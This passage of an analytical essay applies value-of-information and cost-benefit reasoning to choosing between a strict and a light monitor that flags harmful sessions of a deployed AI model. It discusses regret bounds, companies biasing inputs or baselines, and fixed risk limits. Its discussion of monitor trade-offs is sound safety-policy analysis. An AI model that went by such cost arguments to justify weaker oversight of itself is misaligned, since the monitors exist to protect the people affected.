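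The value of information can be finite even when the expected loss is infinite, and the proof is simple. EVPI seems undefined in this case because it becomes one infinite number minus another. Iskandar's results don't cover this case, since they assume that net benefits are bounded.

In a given state, let *A*(*d*) be the loss that option *d* averts and *C*(*d*) its cost, including false alarms and running costs. Its net benefit is *A*(*d*) − *C*(*d*). Let *S* be the strictest option, and suppose that it averts at least as much loss as any other option in every state. Its regret in that state is

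max*d* [*A*(*d*) − *C*(*d*)] − [*A*(*S*) − *C*(*S*)].

No option averts more than *A*(*S*), and no option has a negative cost. The first term is therefore at most *A*(*S*), so

regret of *S* ≤ *A*(*S*) − *A*(*S*) + *C*(*S*) = *C*(*S*).

The most a developer can regret about choosing the strictest option is what that option cost.

For Strict, that cost averages $70,000 per million sessions. EVPI is the lowest expected regret of any option, so it can't exceed $70,000, and neither can EVPPI or EVSI. The developer has to calculate the regret in each state before averaging, because the average net benefits may be infinite.

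The actual value in the example is much lower than the limit. If the high cost of a miss rises from $36,000 to any figure above $57,000, the EVPI is exactly $25,500 per million sessions. The developer would start with Strict, so the information would be valuable only because it might show that misses cost little enough to justify using Light. A developer who fears a catastrophe therefore doesn't have to pay an unlimited amount for research before acting.

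### Where the limit on regret fails

The proof assumes that the strictest monitor's own cost has a finite average. This may be false if blocking a harmless session can cause serious harm, for example by stopping a security team during an attack. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 million loss adds $100 to the average cost of each false alarm. This raises Strict's average cost from $70,000 to $570,000 per million sessions, which makes it much worse than no monitor, while Light still has a net benefit of $63,000. If blocking could cause losses with an infinite average, the proof would give no limit.

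It also assumes that *S* averts the most loss in every state. Strict might not do so if its thousands of false alarms make reviewers careless enough to dismiss a case they would have noticed among Light's 500.

The limit also applies only to the options in the decision model. Suppose a third monitor catches 99% of harmful sessions, including 9% that Strict misses. If one of those missed sessions could cause an enormous loss, the regret from choosing Strict is enormous too. Adding the third monitor to the decision model restores the limit, which now equals that monitor's cost. The strictest option may be not to release the AI model. If the average session is worth 20 cents, that option costs $200,000 per million sessions.

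If the expected loss from misses is infinite, a developer who maximises expected net benefit will always choose the strictest option, even if its advantage depends on a chance of one in a trillion. Leaving the AI unreleased could also cause enormous losses, such as a delay in finding a cure for a disease. If the expected loss from not releasing it is infinite too, expected values can't settle the choice. A developer could cap the losses that it counts or set a fixed safety limit, but would have to defend either as a judgement.

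### Inputs chosen to suit the answer

The analysis so far assumes that the developer is uncertain but sincere. But a company that earns money from releasing models has a reason to choose convenient inputs. It could avoid paying for the million-session audit just by setting the probability of the higher base rate at 10%, because the audit would then have an expected loss of about $9,000.

A credal set doesn't prevent this. A company could choose a narrow set that supports the answer it wants. It could also allow every probability from 0% to 100%, find that the base rate's EVPPI is anywhere from zero to $14,850, and call the evidence inconclusive.

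A company can also change the result through its choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues explain that many AI companies now measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some existing level, against different baselines, including their own previous models and competitors' models. Suppose a miss causes $60,000 of harm, which would make Strict better than Light by $117,000 per million sessions. If attackers could do three quarters of that harm with a competitor's model, the company may count only $15,000, and Light comes out $18,000 ahead. The competitor can reason the same way. Both then run Light, although people would be safer if both ran Strict. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let total risk rise undetected.

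Companies can bias spreadsheets as well as informal judgements. A spreadsheet gives outsiders something to check, but its numbers can also give a biased judgement more authority than it deserves. The company should therefore fix its input ranges and decision rule before it sees the results, and let people who don't profit from the release set the most disputed inputs.

The company should also publish the values at which its decisions would change. For Light and Strict, the most useful are a mean cost of $21,000 per miss and a 12% chance of the higher base rate. Readers who distrust the company's inputs can then compare these values with their own estimates.

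Small distortions usually do little damage when the options are close. A company that reports a mean miss cost of $20,000 when the true figure is $21,500 picks the wrong monitor but loses only $1,500 per million sessions. Large distortions do much more damage. Auditors can eventually expose an understated base rate by counting harmful sessions, but they may never be able to show that a company understated the chance of a catastrophe.

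### Fixed limits or the best net benefit

Some safety-critical industries use fixed limits instead of a company's own cost-benefit calculation. According to Ziosi and colleagues, US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to no more than one in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

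Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms poorly. A fixed limit also protects people who don't share in the profits. A company can't exceed it just because the model has become more valuable, and outsiders can compare companies that use the same limit.

A limit on harm still requires someone to measure the harm. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one harmful session per billion unflagged sessions, auditors would have to read about 3 billion unflagged sessions and find no harmful ones. Aircraft engineers can estimate very low failure rates by combining the measured failure rates of separate parts, but this is much harder when an attacker is looking for a way past all the parts at once. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which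 trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. These are easier to test, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that they show what harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that affect its likelihood.

Strict limits also have drawbacks. *Technology Assessment vs. Technology Appraisal* cites research on drug regulators which found that unwillingness to accept uncertainty leads to worse use of resources and loss of health. Similarly, in Srivastava's PilotGate example, a risk limit gave up far more in net value than it saved in expected losses. A limit that forces a developer to use Strict instead of Light makes sense only if preventing a miss is worth at least $21,000.

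Motivated reasoning can also affect a limit. AI companies generally write their own thresholds and can revise them, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for, such as an allowance for safeguards being weaker than expected.

A company can combine the two approaches if someone outside it sets the limit and the company chooses the option with the greatest net benefit among those that meet the limit. The principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" works similarly for risks between an unacceptable level and a negligible one.

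Value-of-information analysis still applies when expected misses are limited. Suppose a regulator allows at most three expected misses per million sessions. With the original equal chances, Light would be expected to miss four and Strict one, so the developer has to use Strict, which lowers net benefit by $3,000. If the developer learned that the base rate was 5, Light would be expected to miss only two, and switching to it would gain $33,000. The chance of this is one half, so learning the base rate is worth $16,500 per million sessions, compared with $13,500 without the limit.
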